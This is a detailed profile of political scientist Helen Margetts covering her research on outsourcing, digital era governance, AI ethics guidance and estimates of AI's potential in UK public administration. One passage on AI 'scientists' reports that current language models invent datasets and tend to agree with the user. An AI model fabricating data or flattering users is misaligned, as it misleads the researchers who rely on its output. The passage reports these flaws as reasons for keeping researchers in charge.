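# Helen Margetts on AI, Government and Democracy

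## Career, advisory roles and general position on AI

Helen Margetts is a British political scientist who studies how digital technology changes government, public policy and democratic politics. She directed the Oxford Internet Institute, a department of the University of Oxford, from 2011 to 2018. She then ran the public policy programme of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, until June 2025. In June 2026 the London School of Economics (LSE) named her to lead a new institute on technology and society. Most of her writing on AI concerns the ordinary work of the state, such as detecting fraud, forecasting demand for school places and allocating resources, and very little covers the catastrophic risks that many AI safety researchers focus on.

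### From programming to political science

Margetts came to politics from computing. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Helen Margetts*, she took a mathematics degree at Bristol and worked as a programmer and systems analyst for Rank Xerox before starting a master's at LSE in 1989. In a September 2025 interview with Pearson, *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*, she said her courses there covered public administration without anyone mentioning computers. She assumed government must have large systems, and "just wanted to find out where the systems were". She completed a doctorate in government at LSE in 1996, taught at Birkbeck College and became University College London's first professor of political science. She moved to Oxford in 2004. She was the founding editor-in-chief of the journal *Policy & Internet*.

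Margetts told Pearson that her years as a programmer had taught her how often large bureaucracies do irrational things. When she pointed this out, colleagues found it very interesting but asked when the new accounting system would be ready. In her academic work she has continued to study the organisations that use technology. Much of this work concerns state capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions. For AI, this chiefly means the staff, skills, data and systems a government needs to use and regulate the technology. In *Rethinking AI for Good Governance*, Margetts (2022) blamed very large outsourcing contracts for stripping governments of digital expertise.

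Her background as a programmer also shows in her insistence on distinguishing rule-based systems from machine learning. A rule-based system follows instructions written by people, of the form "if this, then that". Machine-learning software finds patterns in data and uses them to classify or predict. A benefits agency trying to catch fraud might use a rule-based system to flag every claimant whose savings exceed a limit, and an official can read that rule, defend it or change it. With machine learning, the agency feeds in past cases, the software finds combinations of features that went with fraud, and each new claim gets a score that perhaps nobody can explain. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a machine-learning system that is trained on large amounts of text and can write and converse.

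Margetts dislikes the phrase "algorithmic governance" because a bureaucracy is itself a set of rules, and so has more in common with older, rule-based software than with machine learning. Machine learning also runs on algorithms, but her distinction holds because it concerns who wrote the rule that decides a case. People write the rules for bureaucracies and older software, while machine learning systems derive theirs from data.

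### The Turing programme

Margetts directed the Alan Turing Institute's public policy programme from its start in May 2018. The institute set it up to help governments use data science and AI. The programme was entirely publicly funded and, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, worked with more than 100 policy-making organisations. The Alan Turing Institute says the programme's results include a tool for setting development priorities, which the United Nations Development Programme backed, and a method for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, which the Council of Europe adopted in 2024. The programme also ran surveys and worked closely with regulators.

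Its early guide to AI ethics soon became part of UK government guidance. David Leslie, then the institute's ethics fellow, was the sole author. In June 2019, the government published official guidance on AI in the public sector, with Leslie's text as the section on ethics and safety, according to the University of Southampton's *Using AI in the public sector* (2019). Margetts ran the programme that supported the guide, but the ideas in it are Leslie's.

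Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, set project teams four goals. A system has to be ethically permissible, given its effects on people's wellbeing, and it has to be fair and non-discriminatory. It also has to deserve public trust by being safe, accurate, reliable, secure and robust. Finally, it has to be justifiable, so that the team can account for both how it built the system and what the system decides.

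Leslie gave teams a set of values for judging whether a project should go ahead (respect, connect, care and protect) and a set of working principles (fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency). A governance process applies both at every stage from design to use. Accountability and transparency let outsiders hold a team responsible for fairness and sustainability. Leslie wanted such principles because a machine cannot bear responsibility, so a person still has to answer for any judgement an office hands to software.

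On fairness he was exact. The minimum is what he called "discriminatory non-harm", and it has four conditions:

- the data are representative, relevant and accurate;
- the model contains no variables or inferences that are unreasonable or morally objectionable;
- the results do not have discriminatory effects on people's lives;
- the staff who use the system have enough training to do so without bias.

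Leslie wanted teams to keep a factsheet on each dataset from an early stage, recording where the data came from and what people did to it. He also wanted effort to be proportionate to the stakes, so a spam filter needs less scrutiny than software that looks for cancer. His most demanding rule applies to models that process social or demographic data. If such a model is too complex for people to confirm that its inferences do not discriminate, the team should choose a more transparent one. Read strictly, this rule would rule out using most large language models for decisions about individuals.

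The guide's effect is harder to judge. In her 2022 essay, Margetts called a framework of "fairness, accountability, trustworthiness, and transparency" the most comprehensive and widely used across UK government. She seems to have meant Leslie's framework or a closely related one. She was then head of the programme that had produced the guide, so this is an insider's judgement, and wide use would not show whether officials built fairer systems as a result.

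The AI Standards Hub was set up to help companies, regulators, academics and civil society groups understand AI standards and take part in writing them, whereas Leslie wrote for teams inside government departments. A technical standard is an agreed written specification, for example of how to test a product, which firms can follow and regulators can refer to. Ministers wanted Britain to have more influence over the standards for AI. The UK Government's *New UK initiative to shape global standards for Artificial Intelligence* announced that the Turing would lead a pilot with the British Standards Institution and the National Physical Laboratory, which already worked on standards and measurement. The hub opened on 12 October 2022. AIhub's *Launch of the AI Standards Hub* (2022) describes a website with a database of standards, training materials and forums, alongside live events and research.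 The hub also publishes surveys of the field and analyses of gaps in it.

### The institute turns to defence

The Turing began to narrow its work before ministers stepped in. In May 2025 the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that the institute was shutting at least 21 projects and that three of its four science and innovation directors had resigned (Parallel Parliament, *Science and Innovation*, 2025). Margetts left in June. In July Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to the institute's chair to ask for a focus on defence, national security and "sovereign" AI capability. By the time the institute launched its new research programme that October, it had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention*. In 2026 UKRI, the national research funder, recommended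 a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core in its *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*.

It is unclear whether the public policy programme formally closed. A question in the Lords in September 2025 raised its "potential closure" after both co-directors had left. The minister, Lord Vallance, neither confirmed nor denied a closure, replying that the institute was independent and was consulting on a move to fewer projects (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025). The programme still had its own pages on the institute's website in 2026, but the latest dated entry in its list of results is from February 2025, which suggests that little has come out under its name since.

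Margetts's colleagues continued their work elsewhere or under other titles. Cosmina Dorobantu, an economist and the programme's other co-director, joined LSE's Data Science Institute in 2025. Leslie is a professor at Queen Mary University of London and director of ethics and responsible innovation research at the Turing. Kobi Hackenburg, an Oxford doctoral student who published experiments on AI persuasion with Margetts, has continued that research with the UK's AI Security Institute.

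Margetts spent 2025–26 on leave from Oxford as a visiting professor at LSE. On 22 June 2026 LSE (2026) announced her appointment as Professor of Political Science and Public Policy in the Department of Government and as director of the Data Science Institute, which she is to turn into a Global Institute for Technology and Society with Dorobantu as co-director. (The headline in LSE's *Latest news from the Data Science Institute* has "Frontier Technologies and Society" instead.) LSE gave no start date. She leaves the Oxford chair she has held since 2004 but stays at Mansfield College, Oxford, as a Senior Research Fellow. In September 2026 LSE also announced $1.5 million for research on AI and the economy from Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, whereas the Turing programme had taken only public funds.

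### The International AI Safety Report and extreme risk

Margetts's most visible link to AI safety in the narrower sense is her role as a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence on advanced AI chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. She is listed in both editions, January 2025 and February 2026.

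Senior advisers review the report. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), a team of more than 30 people writes it, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the senior advisers, to a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The writers consider the comments, use them "where appropriate", and keep full discretion over the content. They can therefore publish a passage that an adviser objects to, and a disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any individual in the writing or advisory groups.

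The 2026 list of 24 senior advisers supports the same point. It includes Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could take control from people, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued at length against that view of AI. They could hardly both endorse every line on loss of control. The 2026 edition also dropped bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered and which are much closer to Margetts's own work.

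Her own remarks on extreme risk are few and short. In the 2022 essay she complained of "media and business school hype over 'superintelligent' robots". She was arguing that if people come to believe the technology will simply wash over them, politicians can hide behind it, as the prime minister did in 2020 when he blamed a "mutant algorithm" for that summer's botched exam results. In the 2025 interview Pearson asked what Alan Turing would have made of the present. Margetts guessed that he would be pleased by the interest but would find the wilder talk of AI utopia and dystopia "completely muddying", and would prefer to see AI used on specific problems, as he had done with the Enigma code.

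Margetts's guess about Turing is doubtful, since he told the audience of a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", to expect machines to take control at some stage. The guess is better evidence of her own view, though still limited. Both remarks treat extreme scenarios as a distraction from accountability and practical use, but neither examines whether such scenarios are likely or offers evidence that talking about them draws attention away from present harms. The research interests on her Oxford profile include digital government, electoral systems and political extremism, but not catastrophic AI risk, and she appears to have published almost nothing on it. An advisers' list and an aside in an interview are not enough to place her on either side of that debate.

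### Why AI needs social science

Margetts repeatedly argues for a larger role for her own disciplines. In *Why AI needs social science*, Dorobantu and Margetts (2025) argue that social science, as the study of people and the systems by which they organise themselves, should help to shape AI alongside computer science. They also argue that AI could transform social science as it has the natural sciences. The publicity for LSE's *AI, technology and society* (2025), a public event at which both spoke, gives two reasons for involving social science: developers train the most advanced models on trillions of fragments of human communication, and the results change economies, institutions and ways of learning.

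Those premises are hard to dispute, but a sceptic would question whether the conclusion follows, because a technology can affect society deeply without its designers needing a sociologist's help. The argument needs examples in which social scientists' knowledge led to a better system or would have prevented a bad one. Another reason to ask for examples is that the two people making the argument now run an institute founded on it.

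Margetts has long promoted computational social science, the study of social behaviour using large digital datasets and computational methods. *Five Recommendations for Social Scientists in responding to big data* (Carrigan, 2014) draws on a post in which she advised social scientists on how to respond to the rapid growth in data. Carrigan, a sociologist, thought his own training in methods had been badly limited. He feared that if social scientists did not respond, data scientists would develop in isolation from the concerns of social research. LSE credits Margetts with doubling the size of the Oxford Internet Institute and making it a multidisciplinary department.

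Her enthusiasm has limits, which she and her co-authors state most clearly in *Toward Responsible AI Scientists for Social Science*, an undated manuscript with Meysam Alizadeh as lead author and Margetts as the second of fifteen. They discuss "AI scientists", systems that form hypotheses, run studies and write up the results with little or no human help. They advise against a race to build such systems for social research and propose an AI "co-scientist", which would assist researchers and leave the final judgements to them.

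Some of their reasons concern weaknesses of current models, which invent datasets, tend to agree with the user and draw analogies that sound right but fail on inspection. Better models may reduce these problems. Other reasons concern the subject itself. Socioeconomic status, for instance, can mean a person's income, a family's income, or a mix of income, wealth, education and occupation, and each choice assumes a theory about what matters. A more capable model would still have to choose, with no correct answer to check against. Researchers could also fish for results by rewording a prompt until the model returns one they like, which means searching through many analyses and reporting only one. Alizadeh and colleagues worry about the volume of papers too. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, while the range of topics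 studied across science narrowed.

They would start with work that others can check, such as reproducing published findings. In one audit they cite, the coding agent Claude Code exactly reproduced the main results of a political science paper. They also sketch a system of several cooperating AI agents. One would set out rival theories of a concept without merging them, another would map the links between theories, methods and findings, and a third would log every prompt and change of specification so that any fishing for results would be on record. They call these components design hypotheses, and when they wrote, nobody had systematically built or evaluated any of them for social science.

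## Theory and case studies: how computers and AI change government

Margetts's claims about AI and the state start from case studies of much older technology. In the 1990s she studied how tax and benefits offices bought and ran their computers. Her findings on outsourcing still shape her recommendations for AI.

### Outsourcing and the loss of expertise

*Computerisation in American and British central government 1975-95* (Margetts, 1996), a doctoral thesis, compared two governments with similar cultures, agencies and contractors but different laws, contracting traditions and approaches to regulation. Neither had built leading-edge systems since the 1970s, and by 1995 contractors were driving computerisation in both. In the United States, growing regulation and competing oversight bodies periodically threatened to stifle new projects, while British departments had so little central guidance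 that they risked losing control of administration and policy. *Information Technology in Government Britain and America* (Margetts, 1999) presented case studies of four agencies: the tax authority in each country, the US Social Security Administration and the UK Benefits Agency.

British outsourcing sped up in the 1990s under new public management, the reform movement that split up public agencies, outsourced their work and managed by targets. In *The Advent of a 'Digital State' and Government-business Relations*, a conference paper Margetts co-wrote, Bastow, Dunleavy and colleagues (2000) counted more than 17,000 staff who had moved from public agencies to computer companies. National Savings alone transferred 4,000 of its 4,150 people to Siemens. European employment law required the new employer to offer equivalent conditions, which only very large firms could easily do, so the biggest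 suppliers grew bigger. Of 37 government contracts worth over £50 million each, the American firm EDS held 44% by annual value. Officials seemed to regard such firms as "on tap but not on top". Margetts and her co-authors doubted this because so few civil servants remained to oversee the contracts.

The broadest test was a study of seven countries: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands and Japan. *Government IT Performance and the Power of the IT Industry* (2004) describes the method. The researchers judged the industry's power by the pattern of contracts, the dominance of the largest firms and how much IT expertise government had kept. They judged performance by the extent of disastrous or cancelled projects, the competitiveness of prices and how modern government systems were compared with those in the country's private sector. They then used a "fuzzy-set" approach,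 which gives each country a degree of membership in a category such as "powerful IT industry" instead of a yes or no. They found that government IT performed worse in countries where the industry was more powerful.

Dunleavy, Margetts and colleagues concluded in *Digital Era Governance* (2008, first edition 2006) that public managers need their own IT experts and a competitive market of suppliers. The Netherlands did best and the UK worst. According to Prospect's *Public sector IT failures* (2005), Dutch agencies split their contracts into packages that rarely exceeded $1 million, while Britain was signing contracts worth billions. The Dutch approach required agencies to keep enough skilled staff to manage all the packages.

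Japan shows why the researchers needed more than one measure of performance. It had cancelled only one government IT project in two decades, yet the book places it with the UK and Australia among the countries whose policies worked less well. Japanese contractors would finish a failing project at a loss and recover the money later, so the government probably paid more. According to a newspaper review reprinted in LSE's *Journal Reviews of Digital Era Governance*, the book describes how Fujitsu's alarmed board flew to London because its British subsidiary wanted to abandon a public project. Japanese ministries would never have hired the firm again after that, while in Britain the damage would soon have passed.

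A comparison of seven countries can't show how much outsourcing contributed to Britain's record, because the countries differ in many other ways. Britain runs services nationally that other large countries leave to states or regions, and big projects fail more often everywhere. Dunleavy and Margetts themselves blamed "political hyperactivism", Parliament's habit of passing tax and welfare changes before anyone had designed the software for them. The criteria also depended on the researchers' judgement, though the political scientist Craig Berry, in another review, called them "qualitative, but credible and comprehensive".

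The correlation also cannot show that outsourcing destroyed expertise, because loss of expertise is part of the measure of industry power. The record of staff transfers is better evidence, but even there cause ran in both directions. Bastow and colleagues report that departments had turned to contractors partly because they could not recruit enough programmers and partly because earlier in-house projects had gone badly. Comparing cases can show how a department loses its skills, and the Dutch example shows that failure on the British scale was avoidable, but such comparisons cannot measure how large the effect was.

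Margetts and Dunleavy (2024) updated this account in *The political economy of digital government*. They drew on 25 interviews in Canberra and 20 in Washington, and for Britain largely on years of meetings with officials, which other researchers cannot easily check. Their main British example is Aspire, a £10 billion contract that the tax authority HMRC signed in 2004 and that took up 84% of its technology spending. When HMRC later tried to take services back, the supplier Capgemini at one point made it extend some of them before releasing others. They also discuss Horizon, the faulty Post Office accounting system that led to the prosecution of hundreds of innocent sub-postmasters. Fujitsu, which built and ran Horizon, admitted withholding evidence of errors it had known about since 1999.

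Cloud computing reversed some of this. A department that rents storage and processing must know what it needs and prepare its own data, so it must employ people who understand both. The Government Digital Service, a central team set up after 2010, also pushed departments to bring work in-house, and the ten largest suppliers' share of the UK market fell from 53% in 2013 to 39% in 2015. But the new arrangements created a new dependence, and departments may now have more of their own experts yet find it just as hard to leave a supplier. In December 2023 Amazon's cloud business began three contracts with HMRC, the Home Office and the benefits department, worth nearly £894 million in total.

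Margetts also co-edited *Paradoxes of Modernization* (2010), a collection on the unintended consequences of public policy reform, with Perri 6 and Christopher Hood. Outsourcing fits that theme because ministers wanted to buy expertise from the market, but their departments ended up unable to judge what was on offer.

### Four tools of government

Why should the loss of some programmers matter so much? Part of the answer lies in a framework that Hood, a scholar of public administration, devised in 1983 and updated with Margetts in *The Tools of Government in the Digital Age* (2007). It sorts everything a government can do into four tools. The digital examples here come from Bastow and colleagues:

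- **Nodality** is a government's position at the centre of society's information networks, which a prime minister uses by posting a message on the Downing Street website.
- **Authority** is the power to compel, as when a court has an offender wear an electronic tag.
- **Treasure** is money and other resources. Privatised electricity needed complex software so that rival suppliers could trade on a single grid.
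- **Organisation** is the capacity to act directly, through staff, skills and equipment, such as the system that took over clerks' work on National Insurance records.

Government can use each tool to gather information or to change behaviour. Hood and Margetts call the first use a "detector" and the second an "effector". An online tax return is a detector, and the electronic tag is an effector.

Bastow and colleagues divided organisation into the ability to run a basic office and specialist expertise. They also quoted Hood's point that a government can derive the other three tools from organisation. A tax authority that cannot change its own software will struggle to collect a new tax, even if it has the legal authority to do so. The framework classifies tools and does not predict which one a government will use or how well, but it explains why Margetts treats a contract for computer services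 as a question about power.

### Three waves of digital era governance

The last chapter of the 2006 book turned these findings into a theory, digital era governance, which holds that digital technology is reshaping how the state is organised. Dunleavy, Margetts and colleagues (2006) put the case more provocatively in *New public management is dead. Long live digital-era governance*. They expected governments to bring fragmented functions back together, organise services around people's needs and make digital systems central to their work, but allowed for "alternative scenarios" in which governments took up the model only in part.

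Justin Keen, a professor of health politics, thought it was too early to declare the old model dead. In a review that LSE reprinted, he asked whether anyone had told governments, since he saw contract-driven policies all over England's public services. He expected the old and new models to coexist for some time. Margetts and Dunleavy documented in 2024 that the big contractors were still influential, which suggests he was right.

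The second wave followed the 2008 financial crisis. Dunleavy and Margetts (2010), in *The second wave of digital era governance*, dated the dominance of new public management to 1980–2002 and revised their model for the period after the crash. Governments short of money moved services online to cut costs, and some brought digital skills back in-house. Margetts and Dunleavy (2013), in *The second wave of digital-era governance*, called their broad model a "quasi-paradigm" rather than claim it was a full paradigm.

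Dunleavy and Margetts (2023), in *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance*, added AI to the theory and organised it around four themes. The first concerns records. A traditional office reduces an interview to a few boxes on a form and discards the rest, so nobody can later use the file to answer a question the form's designer didn't anticipate. A police body camera records the whole encounter, and software can search the footage years later. Citizens can keep records too. A teenager's video of George Floyd's death undermined the Minneapolis police's first account of it. The drawback is surveillance. Dunleavy and Margetts call "big brother" fears well founded and expect them to limit what democratic states can collect about society at large.

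Their second theme, the "robotic state", covers any automated system that changes something in the physical world, from passport gates to flood barriers. The record so far is mixed. In 2023, Britain's passport gates failed at several airports at once, disrupting most normal clearances. Early robots in elderly care made more work for staff, who had to maintain and deploy them.

The third theme is an "intelligent centre" with "devolved delivery", modelled on a logistics company such as Amazon. A central agency gathers data, trains machine-learning models and builds each piece of software once, while local bodies do the work that needs people on site. In education, for example, one school has too few pupils to train a useful model, so the data must be pooled at regional or national level, but teaching still happens in the school.

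Dunleavy and Margetts go further, suggesting that digital technology increasingly calls into question the economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning, at least for medium-sized states. Hayek thought that no planner could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Logistics firms are weak evidence against him, because they plan within markets, using prices they did not have to calculate, and lose customers if they plan badly.

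The fourth theme is "administrative holism", or joining up agencies. Social workers, doctors and police often hold separate pieces of information about the same child and have different thresholds for sharing it or acting on it. AI specialists are also too scarce for dozens of agencies to each hire their own, which is another reason to pool resources. But joining up can do harm. Australia's "robodebt" scheme of 2016–19 combined datasets and made automated decisions to reclaim welfare payments, but its data was inadequate and it became a $750 million scandal. Dunleavy and Margetts say holism works well only if citizens can see that it serves their interests as well as the state's.

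The 2023 article gives many examples from different countries, but no systematic comparison like the one the 2006 book is based on. Its last two themes are partly advice. Dunleavy and Margetts present them as the arrangements that would gain most from the technology, but this does not show that governments are adopting them.

### What AI can do for government

In *Rethink government with AI*, a comment in *Nature*, Margetts and Dorobantu (2019) urged policymakers to use data to make public services "responsive, efficient and fair". They pointed out that Amazon was already sending goods to regional hubs before anyone had bought them, while governments had been slow to apply AI to the data they hold. In her 2022 essay, Margetts drew on that comment to set out three uses for AI: detection, prediction and simulation.

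Detection means finding unwanted behaviour in large amounts of data. The US Securities and Exchange Commission trained a model on past company filings to identify companies that might be manipulating their reported earnings. This kind of detection needs constant updating because offenders change their methods to avoid it.

A government can predict totals, such as how many school places or prison cells it will need. It can also make predictions about individual cases, such as which sites pose the most risk, so that inspectors visit those first.

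The third job, simulation, lets officials test a policy on a model before applying it to people. In an agent-based model, each software "agent" stands for a worker, a firm or a police officer and follows its own rules of behaviour. The researcher changes the policy and watches what the agents do. Early versions were "toy models" with almost no data, but Margetts cites one with 120 million firms and workers. She sees simulation as an alternative to randomised trials, which are slow, expensive and sometimes unethical. It is a weaker test, though, because it relies on the model's rules instead of recording what people actually do, and people may behave differently once the policy changes.

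Margetts is most careful about predictions for individuals, and her main example is child protection. A council that has forecast how many children are at risk will want to know which ones. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives 100 children a risk score of 65%, so that about 65 of them will come to harm. The council can hire enough staff for about 65 cases, but a social worker assessing one child can't tell from the score whether that child is among the 65 or the other 35. Intervening in every case would intrude on about 35 families where no harm was coming, while waiting would leave about 65 children in danger. Margetts calls the meaning of such a number for an individual "highly ambiguous".

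Supporters of these tools could answer that a social worker's own judgement is just as uncertain, and that doctors act on probabilities every day. That reply is fair if the office uses the score to decide whether to visit a family, since a 65% risk is ample reason for a visit. It is weaker if the office uses the score to decide whether to remove a child, because the same risk is a poor reason by itself to do so.

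The example also assumes good calibration, which is hard to achieve. The best-known system, in Pittsburgh, had records of families' dealings with public agencies throughout the children's lives, and few councils have comparable records. Records also miss harm that no agency noticed, so a family that has more contact with agencies may look riskier than it is. Officials do not always treat a score as uncertain. Margetts cites a case study of COMPAS, software that estimates for American judges how likely a prisoner is to reoffend. Practitioners felt that its "research-based" results had reduced their uncertainty.

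In *Resilient government requires data science reform*, a comment also from 2022, MacArthur, Dorobantu and Margetts say that models which only find associations should not determine policy or inform high-stakes decisions. A model might find that children whose families have had many contacts with social services are at higher risk, without showing whether another visit would help. To learn that, officials need a causal model, which estimates what would happen if they acted. The authors prefer causal models to black boxes "no matter how accurate". Taken literally, this rules out most child-risk scores, whereas Margetts's essay only urges caution.

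The essay ends with three proposals. The case studies best support the first, that governments should build their own AI expertise. US border officials could not explain their face-scanning system's failures because the technology belonged to a supplier. In one study of American federal agencies, in-house teams produced most of the AI applications, which suggests that governments can build this expertise. The label "AI" needs some care, however, because Margetts and Dunleavy found that agencies facing 5% budget cuts could protect digital projects by classing them as AI, which was exempt from the cuts.

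Her second proposal is for policy models that cover several areas at once. During the pandemic, officials modelled health, education and the economy separately, although a decision about one affected the others, and British data on deaths arrived weeks late. MacArthur and colleagues suggest combining many specialist models into an "ensemble". This has worked well for forecasting, and US health authorities used it to predict COVID-19 cases. It is less clear how an ensemble would "harmonize" conflicting advice, as MacArthur and colleagues hope. Combining models can improve an estimate of hospital admissions, but it cannot determine how many days of schooling a country should give up to prevent one admission.

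The third and most ambitious proposal is to use AI against structural inequality. Machine-learning systems often pick up bias from records of past decisions, and Margetts wants governments to use those same records to find the bias and correct it. Finding the bias is realistic, since data can show which groups an agency has treated worse. Correcting it is harder, because even with the "unbiased resource allocation methods" she hopes for, somebody has to decide whether fairness means equal spending, equal results or something else.

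### Determinism, delay and a disputed phrase

Dunleavy and Margetts's theory, in which each wave follows new technology, could be called technological determinism, the view that technology determines how societies develop. They reject the label "emphatically", though they name no critic who has applied it to them. They say technology has some influence of its own, which organisations and society channel in many different ways, and they take no position on exactly how. In their earlier work, seven countries bought similar computers and got very different results, which supports their position.

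This defence makes the theory hard to test. Its defenders can attribute reorganisation to the theory's "pressures" and "imperatives", and a lack of it to constitutions, budgets and old habits. The theory would be easier to test if they specified in advance which governments should change first and what would count as a failure.

Kempeneer and Heylen raise the more damaging objection in their literature review, *Virtual state, where are you?* They argue that governments have still not completed their digital transformation, despite having so much data and computing power. Governments invest heavily in new technology but often fail to use it efficiently, appropriately or fairly. Dunleavy and Margetts largely accept this. They quote the National Audit Office's harsh verdict on 25 years of digital government in the UK, and admit that joined-up local services have come more slowly than they expected.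 They answer that change on this scale takes time, and that the third wave will probably need "two decades or more".

That may well be right, but it can't be tested until the 2040s. The outsourcing argument can be tested sooner. If it is right, governments that kept or rebuilt their own expertise should already be getting better results from AI than those that did not. Nobody appears to have repeated the seven-country study to find out. The older cases cannot settle the question because most involve rule-based software. Machine learning may be harder to buy from outside than that software, or it may be easier now that large firms sell it ready-made.

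Margetts also thinks that much writing on the subject exaggerates how new it is. She complained to Pearson about the phrase "algorithmic governance", partly because its users sound as if they "have just discovered digital government". In the 2023 article, she and Dunleavy object that the word "algorithm" applies to any computer system, so government has been algorithmic for decades. This is hard to reconcile with her other objection, that machine learning is less algorithmic than older software, because machine learning cannot be less algorithmic if every program counts as an algorithm.

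In her 2022 essay, Margetts cited a fuller statement of the theory, her book with Dunleavy *Digital Era Governance and Bureaucratic Change*, as an Oxford University Press title of that year. As of December 2026, the book does not seem to have come out.

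## Surveys, interviews and estimates: government's readiness to use and regulate AI

Margetts's case studies show how departments lose their skills, but not how many services work online, how many officials use AI or whether regulators understand it. To find out, she and her colleagues counted websites and transactions, surveyed workers and the public, and interviewed regulators. The earliest of this work is more than 25 years old, and it is useful for checking today's forecasts of what AI will save.

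### A decade of website audits

Between 1999 and 2009 Margetts and Patrick Dunleavy led four studies for the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament. For the first, *Government on the Web* (1999), the team took a census of central government websites, surveyed the heads of departments and agencies, and compared Britain with Australia, Germany, the US and leading private firms. Britain had been ahead of other European governments in the mid-1990s but had lost momentum. Few of its sites let people complete any business online, while Australians already filed 75% of their tax forms electronically.

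The 1999 report also estimated that the Department of Social Security would save £7.7 million if 2% of its callers looked up the answer on its website instead. The department took 160 million phone calls a year, so the saving was about £2.40 for each call avoided.

Ministers then promised to put every suitable service online by 2005. In *Government on the Web II*, Dunleavy, Margetts and colleagues (2002) pointed out that departments tracked this promise by counting the services they offered electronically, regardless of how many people used them. A department could therefore improve its score by putting a form online even if nobody used it. The team wanted departments to measure use instead, though they conceded that the target had been a useful incentive.

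The third study used the widest range of methods. For the National Audit Office's *Government on the internet* (2007), the researchers examined the websites of 300 public bodies, got survey replies from 131 of the 153 largest, and ran software that followed the links between about 750,000 pages. They also paid 70 people to look for government information online, sometimes with any search engine they liked and sometimes only through Directgov, the main government site for citizens. Website quality had improved only slightly since 2001, although government had spent around £6 billion on new IT services between 2000 and 2005. The websites cost an estimated £208 million a year to run, and a third of departments and agencies knew very little about what their online services cost.

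The last study, the National Audit Office's *Communicating with customers* (2009), looked at benefits. It reported that electronic contacts with the Department for Work and Pensions had more than doubled in three years, but the department's own research still described their overall level as "tiny". When someone applied online for Attendance Allowance, a benefit for older people with care needs, staff printed the form and typed a few details into the computer. One letter asking a claimant for three pieces of information ran to 16 sides, with the signature box on page six.

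This department had succeeded the one whose phone bill the team studied in 1999. Many people were now looking up benefits online, as the team had imagined in its earlier estimate. But phone enquiries had also grown significantly, partly because the department was promoting calls as a replacement for paper, and any saving from the website was hard to see.

The UK government's online services are much better now. In a 2025/26 survey by DSIT, its technology department, 82% of adults who used them reported a positive experience, and about half had no problems. Those figures leave out people who don't use the services, who may include those with the most trouble getting online.

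### The 143 million transactions

In March 2024 the Turing programme published a much larger estimate of possible savings in *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tried to estimate how much of central government's paperwork AI could help to automate. Margetts is listed last of the eight authors, and Vincent Straub designed the main index and ran the analysis.

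No official public list of services exists, so they started with one that civil servants maintain, which covers 377 services. For 118 of these, they found records of the number of transactions, mostly from a government data platform that had stopped publishing in 2017. They estimated the rest from each service's type and webpage visits. This gave about 965 million transactions a year. Recorded figures account for 866 million of those, so errors in the estimates make little difference to the total. More than 600 million are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed, many of them made automatically by cameras and insurers.

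Straub and colleagues then set aside services that only give information and some they could not classify or access. That left 201 services in which officials have to decide something, such as whether to issue a passport. These handle 143 million transactions a year.

To score each service, a member of the team read its webpage and guidance and worked out which tasks staff would have to do, choosing from an international list of 193. The average service had about seven tasks, and the most common were filing documents and checking information. The team classed each task as routine or non-routine, and a service's score is the share of its tasks that are routine. The team called a service highly automatable if it scored at least 0.75. Of the 201 services, 149 reached that level, and they handled 84% of the 143 million transactions.

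This result is weaker than "AI could automate 84%" suggests, because the split between routine and non-routine work comes from a 2003 economics paper on computerisation. That paper treated a task as routine if a programmer could write rules for it. A high score therefore identifies work suited to rule-based systems, which Margetts carefully distinguishes from machine learning, and much of the 84% may need only ordinary software. The team separately assessed generative AI, which produces text or images, for 20 services with low scores. They judged its potential to be medium in 14 and high in one.

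The team also had no measure of how much of the work government had already automated. For example, the driving agencies' services all scored as highly automatable in 2024, though drivers had been renewing their car tax online since at least 2007. The team worked from their desks without consulting the people who run the services, and gave every task equal weight because they had no data on how long each takes. On the other hand, they left out local government, the health service and the work of keeping existing claims going, so the true volume of paperwork is far larger.

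To illustrate the opportunity, the paper supposes that AI saves one minute per transaction. Across all 143 million transactions, that is about 2.4 million hours a year. Straub and colleagues assume that a full-time employee works roughly 1,693 hours a year (36.4 hours a week for 46.5 weeks), so the saving equals about 1,400 person-years. (Their figure of 1,200 covers only the highly automatable 84%, although the abstract presents it as the saving for all the complex transactions.) The UK has around 500,000 civil servants, so this is about 0.3% of their working time. Saving ten minutes per transaction would make it nearly 3%.

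The team chose the figure of one minute to show the scale, and nobody measured it. A real saving could be larger or smaller, or even negative if staff had to check the software's work and correct its mistakes. To measure it, a department would need to time the same kind of case with and without the software, count errors and appeals, and subtract the cost of building and running the system. It would also have to show how officials used the time saved, because scattered minutes help only if officials can use them for other work. Margetts complained to Pearson in 2025 that people talk about how much more productive AI will make government but overlook the investment it requires.

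### Generative AI at work

While Straub and colleagues were estimating what AI might do, others in the programme surveyed public servants about how they were using it. Margetts did not co-author either of the surveys below.

In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, Bright, Enock and colleagues surveyed 938 people working in the NHS, schools, universities, social care or the emergency services for *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (2024). About 22% used generative AI at work, ranging from 36% in universities to 11% in social care. Only 32% of users thought their workplace had clear guidance on it. NHS staff said they spent about half their time on bureaucracy and thought that good use of AI could cut this to 30%, saving one day a week.

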